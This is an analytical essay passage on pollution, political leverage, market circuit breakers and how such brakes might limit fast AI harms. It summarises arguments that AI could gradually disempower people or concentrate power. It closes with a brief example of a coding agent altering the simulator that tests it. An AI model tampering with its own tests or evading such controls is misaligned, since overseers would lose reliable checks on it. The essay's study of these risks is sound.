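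They would also need an instrument that the developer doesn't control. A researcher who uses a company's model to judge that company's safety record has a problem like that of Kehoe, whose laboratory contained the lead he was measuring. A rival's model would be better, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same faults.

Companies can also use AI to do research cheaply. Under Kehoe's rule, the industry did not have to prove leaded petrol safe as long as some doubt remained about its harm, and AI could produce a plausible objection to every unfavourable study within hours. The effect of independent evidence therefore depends on how much proof the law requires. The EPA had interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing it to protect the public without "irrefutable evidence of harm", and in 1976 the full court let the agency's rule stand.

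## Oil pollution in the Niger Delta and states that do not need their people

People in Nigeria's Niger Delta have lived with oil spills for over half a century. Unlike the lead in petrol, the oil was easy to see and smell, and in 2011 United Nations scientists published measurements of the damage, taken at the Nigerian government's request. The clean-up is still far from complete. The victims had evidence but little leverage, because the government got most of its money from oil and hardly any from them.

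According to *Oil Spillage and Heavy Metals Toxicity Risk in the Niger Delta, Nigeria*, oil and gas supplied about 80% of government revenue in 2004, and virtually all of the oil came from the Delta. Suppose a government collects 100 a year and could clean up a polluted region for 10. If it refuses, people strike and withhold taxes, and its non-oil revenue falls by a quarter. A government that gets 20 from oil and 80 from other sources loses 20, so cleaning up is cheaper. One that gets 80 from oil loses only 5, so it saves money by ignoring the region. People in the second country are just as angry, but they can make cleanup the cheaper choice only by stopping the flow of oil.

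Protests by the Ogoni, a people in the east of the Delta, led Shell to abandon production in their territory in 1993. Two years later, the military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists. Armed groups elsewhere in the Delta later attacked pipelines and cut the country's oil output, and in 2009 the government offered the fighters an amnesty and monthly payments. It made no comparable offer to farmers and fishers who had lost their livelihoods but had not disrupted oil production.

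### What the United Nations measured in Ogoniland

A team from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) spent 14 months examining more than 200 places in Ogoniland. It took soil from 780 boreholes, drilled 142 wells to sample groundwater and reviewed over 5,000 medical records. In at least ten communities, the drinking water contained high levels of hydrocarbons, the compounds that make up oil. In the worst affected, Nisisioken Ogale, families drank from wells containing benzene, which causes cancer, at over 900 times the World Health Organization's guideline. Eight centimetres of refined oil floated on the groundwater there, reportedly from a spill more than six years earlier. The site is close to one of the state oil company's pipelines, so the government may have been the polluter as well as the regulator.

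Shell's Nigerian subsidiary had not followed its own procedures for maintaining its equipment. When it cleaned up spills, it treated only the top layer of soil, assuming oil would not sink deeper. UNEP found oil at least five metres down in 49 cases, and some land that looked unharmed was severely contaminated underground. The subsidiary had cleaned up the visible damage, much as Wentworth's developers removed the error messages and left the faults.

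Some of the findings favoured the industry. Eating local fish did not endanger people's health, despite their fears. Thieves who boiled stolen crude in makeshift stills also did serious damage. As their trade grew between 2007 and 2011, the Bodo West area lost a tenth of its healthy mangrove.

UNEP estimated that individual patches of contaminated land would take up to five years to clean and the worst mangroves up to 30, but work on the creeks could not begin until every leak had stopped. It asked the government and the oil industry for $1 billion to cover the first five years. The damage to the land and water could therefore be reversed, but it would take about a generation.

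### Deaths among newborns

Some of the harm to people was irreversible. *Effect of oil spills on infant mortality in Nigeria* (Bruederle and Hodler, 2019) combined records of 5,296 spills with a national survey in which mothers listed all their births. Families who live near pipelines may differ from other families, so the study compared siblings conceived before and after the first recorded spill within ten kilometres of their mother's home. Among 5,043 infants, a spill before conception raised deaths in the first month of life by about 38 per 1,000 births. The sample average was 37, so a nearby spill roughly doubled a newborn's risk of dying.

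The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 68. Spills during pregnancy had no significant effect on these deaths, which is surprising if oil harms the fetus. *The Effect of Oil Spills on Infant Mortality* (Bruederle and Hodler, 2017) suggests, based on clinical research, that toxic substances may build up in a woman's fat before she conceives and enter her blood during pregnancy. The estimated effect was also smaller inside the Delta than outside it, perhaps because the Delta had so many earlier spills that the older siblings had been exposed to oil too. Researchers studying lead exposure had the same trouble finding an unexposed group. Applied to the whole country, the result implies that spills killed around 16,000 newborns in 2012.

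The companies also influenced the evidence about who was to blame. Nigeria's official spill monitor attributes 75% of spills to sabotage or theft and only 15% to causes the operator is responsible for, but it relies heavily on the oil companies for its data. The companies have reason to blame thieves, since they could have to pay compensation for a spill caused by corrosion. The cause matters less to the people drinking the water, and the government can order a clean-up whoever caused the spill.

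### Redress from foreign courts

Victims received much of their money through courts in Europe. In Bodo, a fishing community in Ogoniland, a pipeline weld failed in August 2008. According to *Conflicts*, Shell's subsidiary said it learned of the leak only in October, and then took over a month to repair it. A second leak began that December and ran for 74 days. More than 13,000 people could no longer fish in the creek. The community sued in London, and in 2015 the subsidiary agreed to pay £55 million, including about £2,200 each to some 15,600 people.

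Four Nigerian farmers had meanwhile sued Shell in the Netherlands over oil spills, with the help of a Dutch environmental group. A court in The Hague rejected most of their claims in 2013. In 2021 an appeal court held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for two of the spills, and Shell settled the following year without admitting liability.

| Spills | Where people sued | Outcome | Years from spill to settlement |
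|---|---|---|---|
| Ejama-Ebubu, 1970 | Nigeria | About $111 million (2021) | 51 |
| Three villages, 2004–2007 | Netherlands | €15 million (2022) | 15–18 |
| Bodo, 2008 | England | £55 million (2015) | 6 |
| Ogale and Bille, various dates | England | Full trial still to come | – |

In the first row, a community got a large payment through the Nigerian courts, but only after about 30 years of litigation. Other Nigerian claimants have had less success. Simon (2026) reported in *Pollution* in July that a federal court had dismissed a suit against Shell by the Ekpetiama Kingdom, a Delta community. The community's king had wanted to stop Shell from selling its onshore business, according to Modern Ghana's *Nigerian court dismisses suit challenging Shell's divestment*.

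Shell had already completed that sale in 2025, for up to $2.4 billion. The University of St. Gallen's *HSG research on oil spills in Nigeria* (2023) describes how a commission in Bayelsa, one of the Delta's states, asked in 2023 for $12 billion to repair the damage there. Most of the money was to come from the oil companies. If victims can sue only the new owners, Shavell's condition that a defendant should have assets roughly equal to the harm may be hard to meet.

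The case in the last row concerns Ogale, where UNEP found the benzene, and Bille, another Delta community. The two sides argued for years about whether English courts could hear the claims against the parent company, until the UK Supreme Court let the claims proceed in 2021. Shell argues that criminal gangs caused most of the damage through "endemic oil theft", according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*. In September 2026, the High Court allowed the communities to pursue allegations, still unproven, that Shell's witnesses had given false or misleading evidence, and allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026) reports that the court can examine them before the full trial.

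Judges in London and The Hague could help the victims because their governments did not depend on Nigerian oil revenue and because Shell had offices and assets in their jurisdictions. In effect, the victims relied on countries where companies have to obey the courts. But the foreign judges could only make Shell pay for particular spills. They could not make Nigeria regulate its oilfields or repair the state company's pipelines.

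### The clean-up after ten years

Nigeria launched the Ogoni clean-up in June 2016, almost five years after UNEP reported on the pollution there. Goodluck Jonathan, the president who received the report, came from the Delta but left office before the clean-up began. So having a president from the Delta was not enough to get its people a prompt response.

The results of the clean-up are disputed. The government's clean-up agency, HYPREP, says it has restored 560 hectares of mangrove and begun work on another 438 (allAfrica, *Hyprep Restores 560 Hectares of Ogoni Wetlands, Expands Climate Resilience Drive*, 2026). More than 50 representatives of civil society groups toured its main sites in July 2026 and praised its progress (Agbalama, *Civil Society Groups Commend HYPREP's Progress in Ogoni Clean-Up*, 2026), but an organised tour is weak evidence about the places it did not include. An Ogoni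 business group in America says that the water is still polluted and that politicians have turned the agency into a source of contracts and kickbacks.

Public accounts might settle some of this, but ThisDay's *Ogoni* (2026) reports that auditors have queried N400 billion of the agency's finances. A committee of Nigeria's House of Representatives is investigating why the agency submitted no audited accounts for 2017 to 2021 and why it paid consultants N986 million without evidence that they did the work. After agency officials repeatedly failed to appear, the committee's chairman threatened in October 2026 to compel them. The chairman of the agency's board defends the spending and points out that nobody can see money spent on cleaning soil underground.

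The government is close to restarting oil production in Ogoniland. It now needs peaceful access to the land, which gives the Ogoni something to bargain with. In November, ThisDay reported that an Ogoni community was demanding that the government and Shell carry out UNEP's recommendations before anybody drills. If leverage matters as much as the arithmetic of oil revenue suggests, this demand should achieve more than the previous 15 years of complaints, at least until the new wells are running.

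The Delta shows that a harm can continue for decades despite measurements, lawsuits and elections, which Nigeria has held since 1999. It doesn't prove that oil revenue caused the neglect. Corruption, theft and armed conflict also made cleanup harder, and a poor country without oil might have done no better.

### Complaints that worked in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, yet some of their complaints about pollution work very well. The best evidence is an experiment reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024). China's government requires 24,620 large industrial plants to install instruments that measure their emissions and to publish the results every hour. These plants produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions, and over a third of them broke the limits at some point in 2019. Regulators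 could see every violation but often did nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. They did nothing for about a seventh of the plants. For five sevenths, volunteers responded to each violation with a private complaint to the regulator or the company by message, website or telephone. For the last seventh, volunteers posted the complaint publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the local regulator. The experiment ran from May to December 2020 and covered nearly 3,000 violations.

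Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60% compared with the group that got no complaints, while private complaints with nearly the same wording reduced them by about 25%. Plants in the public group also cut the sulphur dioxide concentration in their emissions by 12%.

Officials already knew about the pollution from the instruments, so all they learned from a complaint was that somebody minded. When the complaint was posted on Weibo, other citizens learned this too. The experiment therefore comes close to separating political voice from the feedback channel. In a further test that supports this reading, the researchers paid for about ten extra likes and shares on half of the public posts. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply to those posts and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site.

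Officials might simply have moved their inspectors from one plant to another. To check, the researchers targeted 95% of the plants in some cities and 70% in the rest. Plants without complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5% lower in those cities, although this result is marginally significant.

Interviews with regulators suggested why they responded. Local politicians, who influence regulators' careers, want growth and quietly tell them to go easy on important firms. But a protest can end a career, so regulators watch social media for anger that might spread. Leniency is the safer choice only until someone complains publicly.

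The remedy was also cheap, because nearly all the large plants that the researchers visited already had the equipment they needed, and some had switched it off to save on running costs. The national government had set the limits, published the data and invited people to complain. A post with ten likes is unlikely to bring about a billion-dollar clean-up in Ogoniland, but officials who face no election did respond within months because they were afraid of unrest. Their fear gives the public leverage, which would weaken if a government could use AI to predict and prevent protests.

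### How people could lose leverage gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centers on this kind of loss of leverage. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work and thought. A company has to pay wages, and people spend those wages on things they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

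Governments depend on people for taxes, which gives them a reason to educate workers and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. They need officials to apply the law, who can use their discretion to soften a harsh rule. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

Next, AI replaces this work. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to competitors that don't, and countries that insist on them fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think those who resist will eventually be displaced. As this goes on, strikes cost employers less and tax revolts cost governments less. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees did.

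Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Citizens would find it harder to understand what the government was doing, and the government would lose less by ignoring them. It could then reduce their rights without losing much.

Kulveit and colleagues use oil-funded states as an existing example of states that do not need their people. Political scientists call them rentier states because they are funded by rent from a resource instead of by taxes. Such a government needs to keep only a few groups loyal, such as the army and the wealthy, and it can pay them out of its oil income. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits to become less responsive to its people for the same reason.

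A healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one, as governments have restrained companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing what people think of being replaced. AI systems that shape what people want or believe could make this easier. Correcting a problem can also weaken the institution that does it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays a generous income to everyone who has lost a job. The payments solve the problem of poverty, but people who used to fund the government now depend on it, which takes away their leverage over the government and gives it leverage over them.

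In the paper's milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable use, and they can't change this. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument about the people who control AI. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because it pays, and that this investment will stop paying once AI can do the work. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first, then more senior ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually nobody may be in control, but Drago and Laine worry more about a small group of owners and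 officials who are in control and have no reason to share. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that people keep some bargaining power.

### Whether oil states are a fair comparison

Some countries have grown rich on natural resources without neglecting their people. Norway, the standard example, pays the state's oil income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, so taxes still pay for most of the budget. Botswana relies heavily on diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966.

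Political scientists also disagree about how common the resource curse is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil, mostly in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered the spread of democracy since then. If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource does political damage mainly when rulers collect the income themselves. AI profits now go mostly to companies, but a government that came to depend on taxing those profits would move closer to that situation.

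Norway and Botswana show that the resource curse is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it arranged its finances so that the government would still need taxpayers. Many countries that develop AI also start with strong institutions, so Norway is a better guide to their future than Nigeria.

AI could reduce a state's need for its people more than oil has. Oil replaces people only as a source of revenue. Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors, and so does every dictatorship funded by oil. An AI system that could do those jobs would remove the dependence that remains even in the worst oil states. The victims of an oil state can also sometimes turn to courts in countries that don't depend on oil revenue, as Bodo's fishers did in London. That option might disappear if every major government came to rely on AI as oil states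 rely on oil.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could help ordinary people. They can use AI themselves to organise, understand a budget or earn a living, whereas a government can fence off an oilfield. They could also own shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect them for long, and cite an argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. That example is only partly discouraging, because the aristocracy lost its dominance over several generations and mostly stayed comfortable.

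### Whether aligned AI would protect people

Critics of the argument say that it leaves out the AI systems' own goals. AI systems that do what people want would warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. A government could starve its citizens only if its AI systems disregarded human wishes or human rulers ordered them to do it. The first case is misaligned AI and the second is a seizure of power, both familiar problems. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a route to these problems, and people who solved both would have little left to fear from it.

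The reply depends on whom a system is aligned with, a question Korinek and Balwit raise. An AI system that served an oil company perfectly would have helped Ogale only if the company had cared about Ogale or had something to lose there. Kulveit and colleagues add that everyone can get what they ask for and still dislike the result. Each manager who replaces a department with AI may act sensibly, and each AI system may follow its instructions, while workers as a whole lose their bargaining power.

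This reply is convincing as long as AI systems serve mainly the people who pay for them. It is weaker if everyone has a capable AI system that represents them. Bargaining was too expensive for the factory's 900 neighbouring households, and AI representatives might do it for almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues propose such "AI delegates" as one remedy. But representatives lower only the cost of bargaining. The households also need something to offer or withhold, because even an excellent negotiator can't get much for a client whom the other side can safely ignore. Secure legal rights would greatly strengthen the households' position, but somebody would have to keep enforcing those rights after the government no longer needed the people who held them.

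Another criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues describe the past too kindly. Governments and companies have often treated people badly while depending on their labour, and people got richer anyway. The factory's neighbours, American children and the Ogoni all lived under institutions staffed entirely by humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done abhorrent things, but argue that dependence limits how bad things get, because a government that needs people will collapse if too many of them starve or flee. On that reading, people's leverage may have prevented far worse outcomes than polluted water, even though it was never enough to secure clean water.

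### Voters and data centres

American voters tested their remaining influence over the AI industry on 3 November 2026, when they voted on local measures to restrict the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are ordinary externalities like those the factory's neighbours suffered.

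These votes count against any claim that people will fail to notice what AI is doing to them, or that the richer side always wins, since some of the companies involved were among the best funded in the world. Voters prevailed because a data centre needs a particular piece of land, a power line and a permit, and local governments control some of these, so residents could withhold something the companies needed.

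These local votes do not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who expect votes to lose their force only after AI has replaced much human work. In 2026 American governments still rely mainly on taxes from people. A company that loses a vote in one town can also build in another town or country, so the votes determined where some data centres will go more than how many there will be. A harder test would be a town whose budget came mostly from data centres voting to close them, or a national government that depended on AI profits losing a vote about AI and obeying it.

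An argument risks becoming impossible to refute if its proponents can dismiss every current success as premature. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this by proposing things to measure, including labour's and AI's shares of national income and how effectively democratic procedures influence policy. Their argument would be much weaker if labour's share fell a long way and governments remained as responsive as before. It would look stronger if higher levels of government started overruling local votes on data centres as those governments came to depend more on the industry.

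As people lose leverage, their interventions take longer, so they could break Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's timing rule even if the world changed slowly. Suppose a government takes five years to meet a popular demand today, and this delay doubles every decade as it relies less on its people. Voters who make their demand now get what they want in year 5, while those who wait 20 years for clearer evidence face a 20-year delay and get it in year 40. Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and its spending rule in 2001, while its government still depended on taxpayers who could object.

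## The 2010 Flash Crash: harm faster than people can react

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, before any regulator had worked out what was happening. Computer programs drove much of the fall, and a computer at a Chicago exchange interrupted it by stopping one market for five seconds. It was applying an automatic brake, a rule fixed in advance that halts an activity without waiting for a human decision. If AI systems do harm too quickly for councils and courts to respond, brakes like this are the obvious substitute.

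### Thirty-six minutes in May

The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A buyer gains if the index rises and loses if it falls, without owning the shares. In May 2010 each contract was worth about $55,000. A fund that owns many shares can sell E-minis as insurance, since it gains on the contracts when share prices fall.

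Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund company then set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The times below come from the joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

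| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7%, as offers to buy drop below 1% of their morning level |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer halts E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at sensible prices |
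| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was its proxy objective, standing in for how much selling the market could absorb, and price was an omitted good. On a normal day the proxy might have worked, because heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers.

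Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They bought some of the fund's contracts and passed them to one another, trading over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so that the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although nobody new wants any. The fund's sale took 20 minutes, whereas it had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using staff as well as programs that considered price and time.

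The high-frequency traders did not panic. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared every account's E-mini trades that day with those of the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders responded to prices in the same way throughout. But the firms that made a business of buying and quickly reselling never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 however calmly they behaved.

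Trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or unacceptable risks. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but when many paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Only stub quotes remained. Firms that must quote a price at all times post these at absurd levels, such as a penny, without expecting anyone to accept them. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price. Some shares sold for as little as a cent, and others for as much as $100,000.

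### Why the damage stayed small

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) already had its trading pause in place before the crash. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, the pause took effect when a chain of stop-loss orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a new opening price.

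Buyers came back during the pause. The price rose even as the fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts over the next few minutes, so the pause worked without anyone having to identify the seller or persuade it to stop. We can't prove from one event that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices would have attracted buyers eventually. But the price had been falling by more than 1% every ten seconds or so, and it stabilized as soon as trading resumed.

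The E-mini trades only on the CME, so one computer could stop the whole E-mini market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also paused trading in individual shares, unusually often that afternoon, but traders could still buy and sell those shares on other exchanges.

After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. level. That covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. The cut-off was crude. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 lost $23. Still, few harms can be undone this way. A trade can be, because it is an entry in a ledger, and if the exchange strikes it out within hours, both sides are roughly where they started. But a trader who expects the exchange to cancel a bargain purchase has less reason to step in and buy during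 a crash. Regulators later wrote clearer standards for which trades would stand.

The authorities also had detailed trading records. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC collected data on over 19 billion traded shares, along with the best prices on each exchange for every millisecond of the day. The regulators therefore didn't have to rely on the industry's own scientist, as the critics of leaded petrol did. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the two regulators' preliminary findings, published on 18 May, and their full report, published on 30 September. Even with good records, the investigation was neither quick nor complete. American prosecutors did not charge a British trader, Navinder Sarao, until 2015, when they accused him of misleading the E-mini market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

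### The new brakes and the morning of 24 August 2015

In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. A single mistaken trade could trigger this halt, so in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, which exchanges began to use in April 2013. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the new rule prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

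The SEC also tightened the market-wide halt rule, which the 2010 crash had not triggered. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

These rules were first seriously tested on Monday, 24 August 2015, after bad news from Asian markets. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 trading halts that day, of which 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange at a price that should match the value of what the fund owns. One financial adviser's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. Their stop-loss orders were meant to limit losses to 15% but went through at a 30% loss.

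Part of the trouble was that one precaution hid information that others relied on. The NYSE opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and five minutes into trading it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, so firms that trade funds had to guess the value of the funds' holdings. The published index also understated the fall, because it used Friday's closing price for any share the NYSE had not yet opened. If half an index hasn't opened and the other half is down 8%, the published figure shows a fall of 4%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints SEC staff findings that the official index fell by at most 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. The index therefore never triggered the market-wide halt at 7%. That may have been fortunate, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, but nobody had decided against a halt.

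The price bands had a similar flaw. When a share or fund opened without a trade, the rule centred its band halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Suppose a fund is worth $40, but the only offers at the open are to buy at $20 and to sell at $42. The midpoint is $31, so a 10% band forbids any trade above $34.10 and keeps the price from returning to $40. An analysis by the exchanges, filed with the SEC, found that most halts that morning were in securities that had opened without a trade. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows.

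Trading was harder to restart than to stop. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, criticized the exchanges for using different methods to set the first price after a halt and to handle waiting orders. The industry had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than its own products, but about a year later the exchanges agreed to coordinate their rules. One comment submitted to the SEC said that five-minute halts were too short for prices to settle, and that some funds therefore halted again as soon as they reopened.

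The halts can't explain all of the mispricing, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also traded far below the value of its holdings, although all of those companies had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers. According to the same comment to the SEC, the bands prevented many plainly mistaken trades. Without them, shares might again have traded for pennies in August 2015. The brakes probably helped on balance, but they needed repair, and the exchanges did not correct the midpoint rule until July 2016.

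### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. A few days earlier, a technician installing new code had missed one of eight servers. The old code on that server had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling after the orders were complete.

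The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that Knight turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight bore almost all of this. Other traders got somewhat worse or better prices. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to absorb the losses from most of its mistakes. Investors rescued the firm, and it later merged with a rival.

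Knight therefore faced something close to strict liability, which gave it a very strong reason to install a control that would stop faulty orders, but it hadn't done so. The account that collected the stray shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 required brokers to have automatic limits, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first penalty for breaking it. The fine may well have persuaded other brokers to check their systems, but it came after Knight's own loss, which was complete within an hour.

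### Crypto without a common brake

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell steeply in a market that had few of these protections. Many traders were using perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Exchanges let them bet far more than they had deposited. Someone who bets ten times their deposit on a rising price loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that exchanges offered ratios as high as 125 times, at which a fall of 0.8% is enough. The CME limits index futures to around 10 to 15 times.

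When a trader's deposit is nearly gone, the exchange forcibly closes the bet, which is called liquidation. Closing a bet that the price will rise means selling, which pushes the price lower and uses up the next trader's deposit. White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, notes that there was no system-wide pause to give buyers time to return. On Binance, the largest exchange, one token appeared to fall from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent.

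Estimates of total liquidations differ by about a factor of two. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports a record $19 billion. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. Both figures measure the full size of the liquidated bets, which is more than traders lost. Liquidating a $10,000 bet backed by a $1,000 deposit adds $10,000 to the total, though the trader loses about $1,000. A law firm's note, SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, is therefore misleading when it describes $19.3 billion as "value destroyed".

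Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Binance no longer publishes a record of each liquidation, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found when it tried to study the crash in detail. The cause is also disputed. Binance admitted technical faults but denied that they had started the fall. According to its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, prices reached their low by 21:21 UTC, whereas three tokens that customers had used as deposits moved far from their intended values only after 21:36. In 2010, regulators could check such a claim against their own data.

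Crypto exchanges did have one automatic rule, but it protected the exchange. If a losing trader owes more than the deposit and nobody will take over the bet, the exchange closes other traders' winning bets to cover the gap. Hyperliquid, another exchange, closed about $2.1 billion of positions this way. Chitra says this took 12 minutes, while *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives nearly the same total but describes a five-minute burst. A trader who owned coins and had bet on a fall as insurance could lose that insurance during the crash. Chitra, who works for a crypto risk-management firm, estimates that Hyperliquid took $45–52 million more of the winners' profits than it needed.

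The closures were also final by design. When a traditional clearing house shares out losses, people usually make the decisions and courts can hear disputes. Binance instead chose which customers to compensate. It paid $283 million to those who had lost money because of the three tokens, then promised another $300 million, plus $100 million in cheap loans, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

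A pause on Binance alone might not have helped much, because trading would have continued on other exchanges, as it did with individual shares in 2010. Stopping all crypto trading for five seconds would require dozens of companies in different countries to agree on a trigger.

### Which AI harms a brake could stop

Share trading is unusually well suited to automatic brakes because a sudden plunge in price is a known danger, the exchange monitors every price in real time, and it can cancel many of the bad trades that get through. Under those conditions, a brake can shorten the review interval in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's timing rule from months to seconds.

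Like the Flash Crash, some harms from AI can be stopped and partly reversed. If an AI agent pays a company's bills, the bank can cap the agent's hourly spending and reverse some of the payments. If the agent edits the company's files, the company can block mass deletions and restore a backup. AI laboratories have also begun to write rules for halting their own systems.

Data theft is harder to reverse, because no authority can undo the copying. A company can measure how much data leaves its computers and cut the connection above some limit, but the cutoff has to work the first time. The limit therefore has to be low, which means more false alarms. The CME could use a sensitive trigger because a false alarm paused trading for only five seconds. A false alarm would be far more disruptive at a hospital that depended on an AI system, and its managers would be tempted to raise the limit until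 the cutoff rarely triggered.

A brake also has to rely on a measurement that the system can't change. In August 2015, the market-wide halt failed by accident, because of stale prices. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that alters the simulator meant to test it. A brake connected to that simulator would never trigger, however fast it was.

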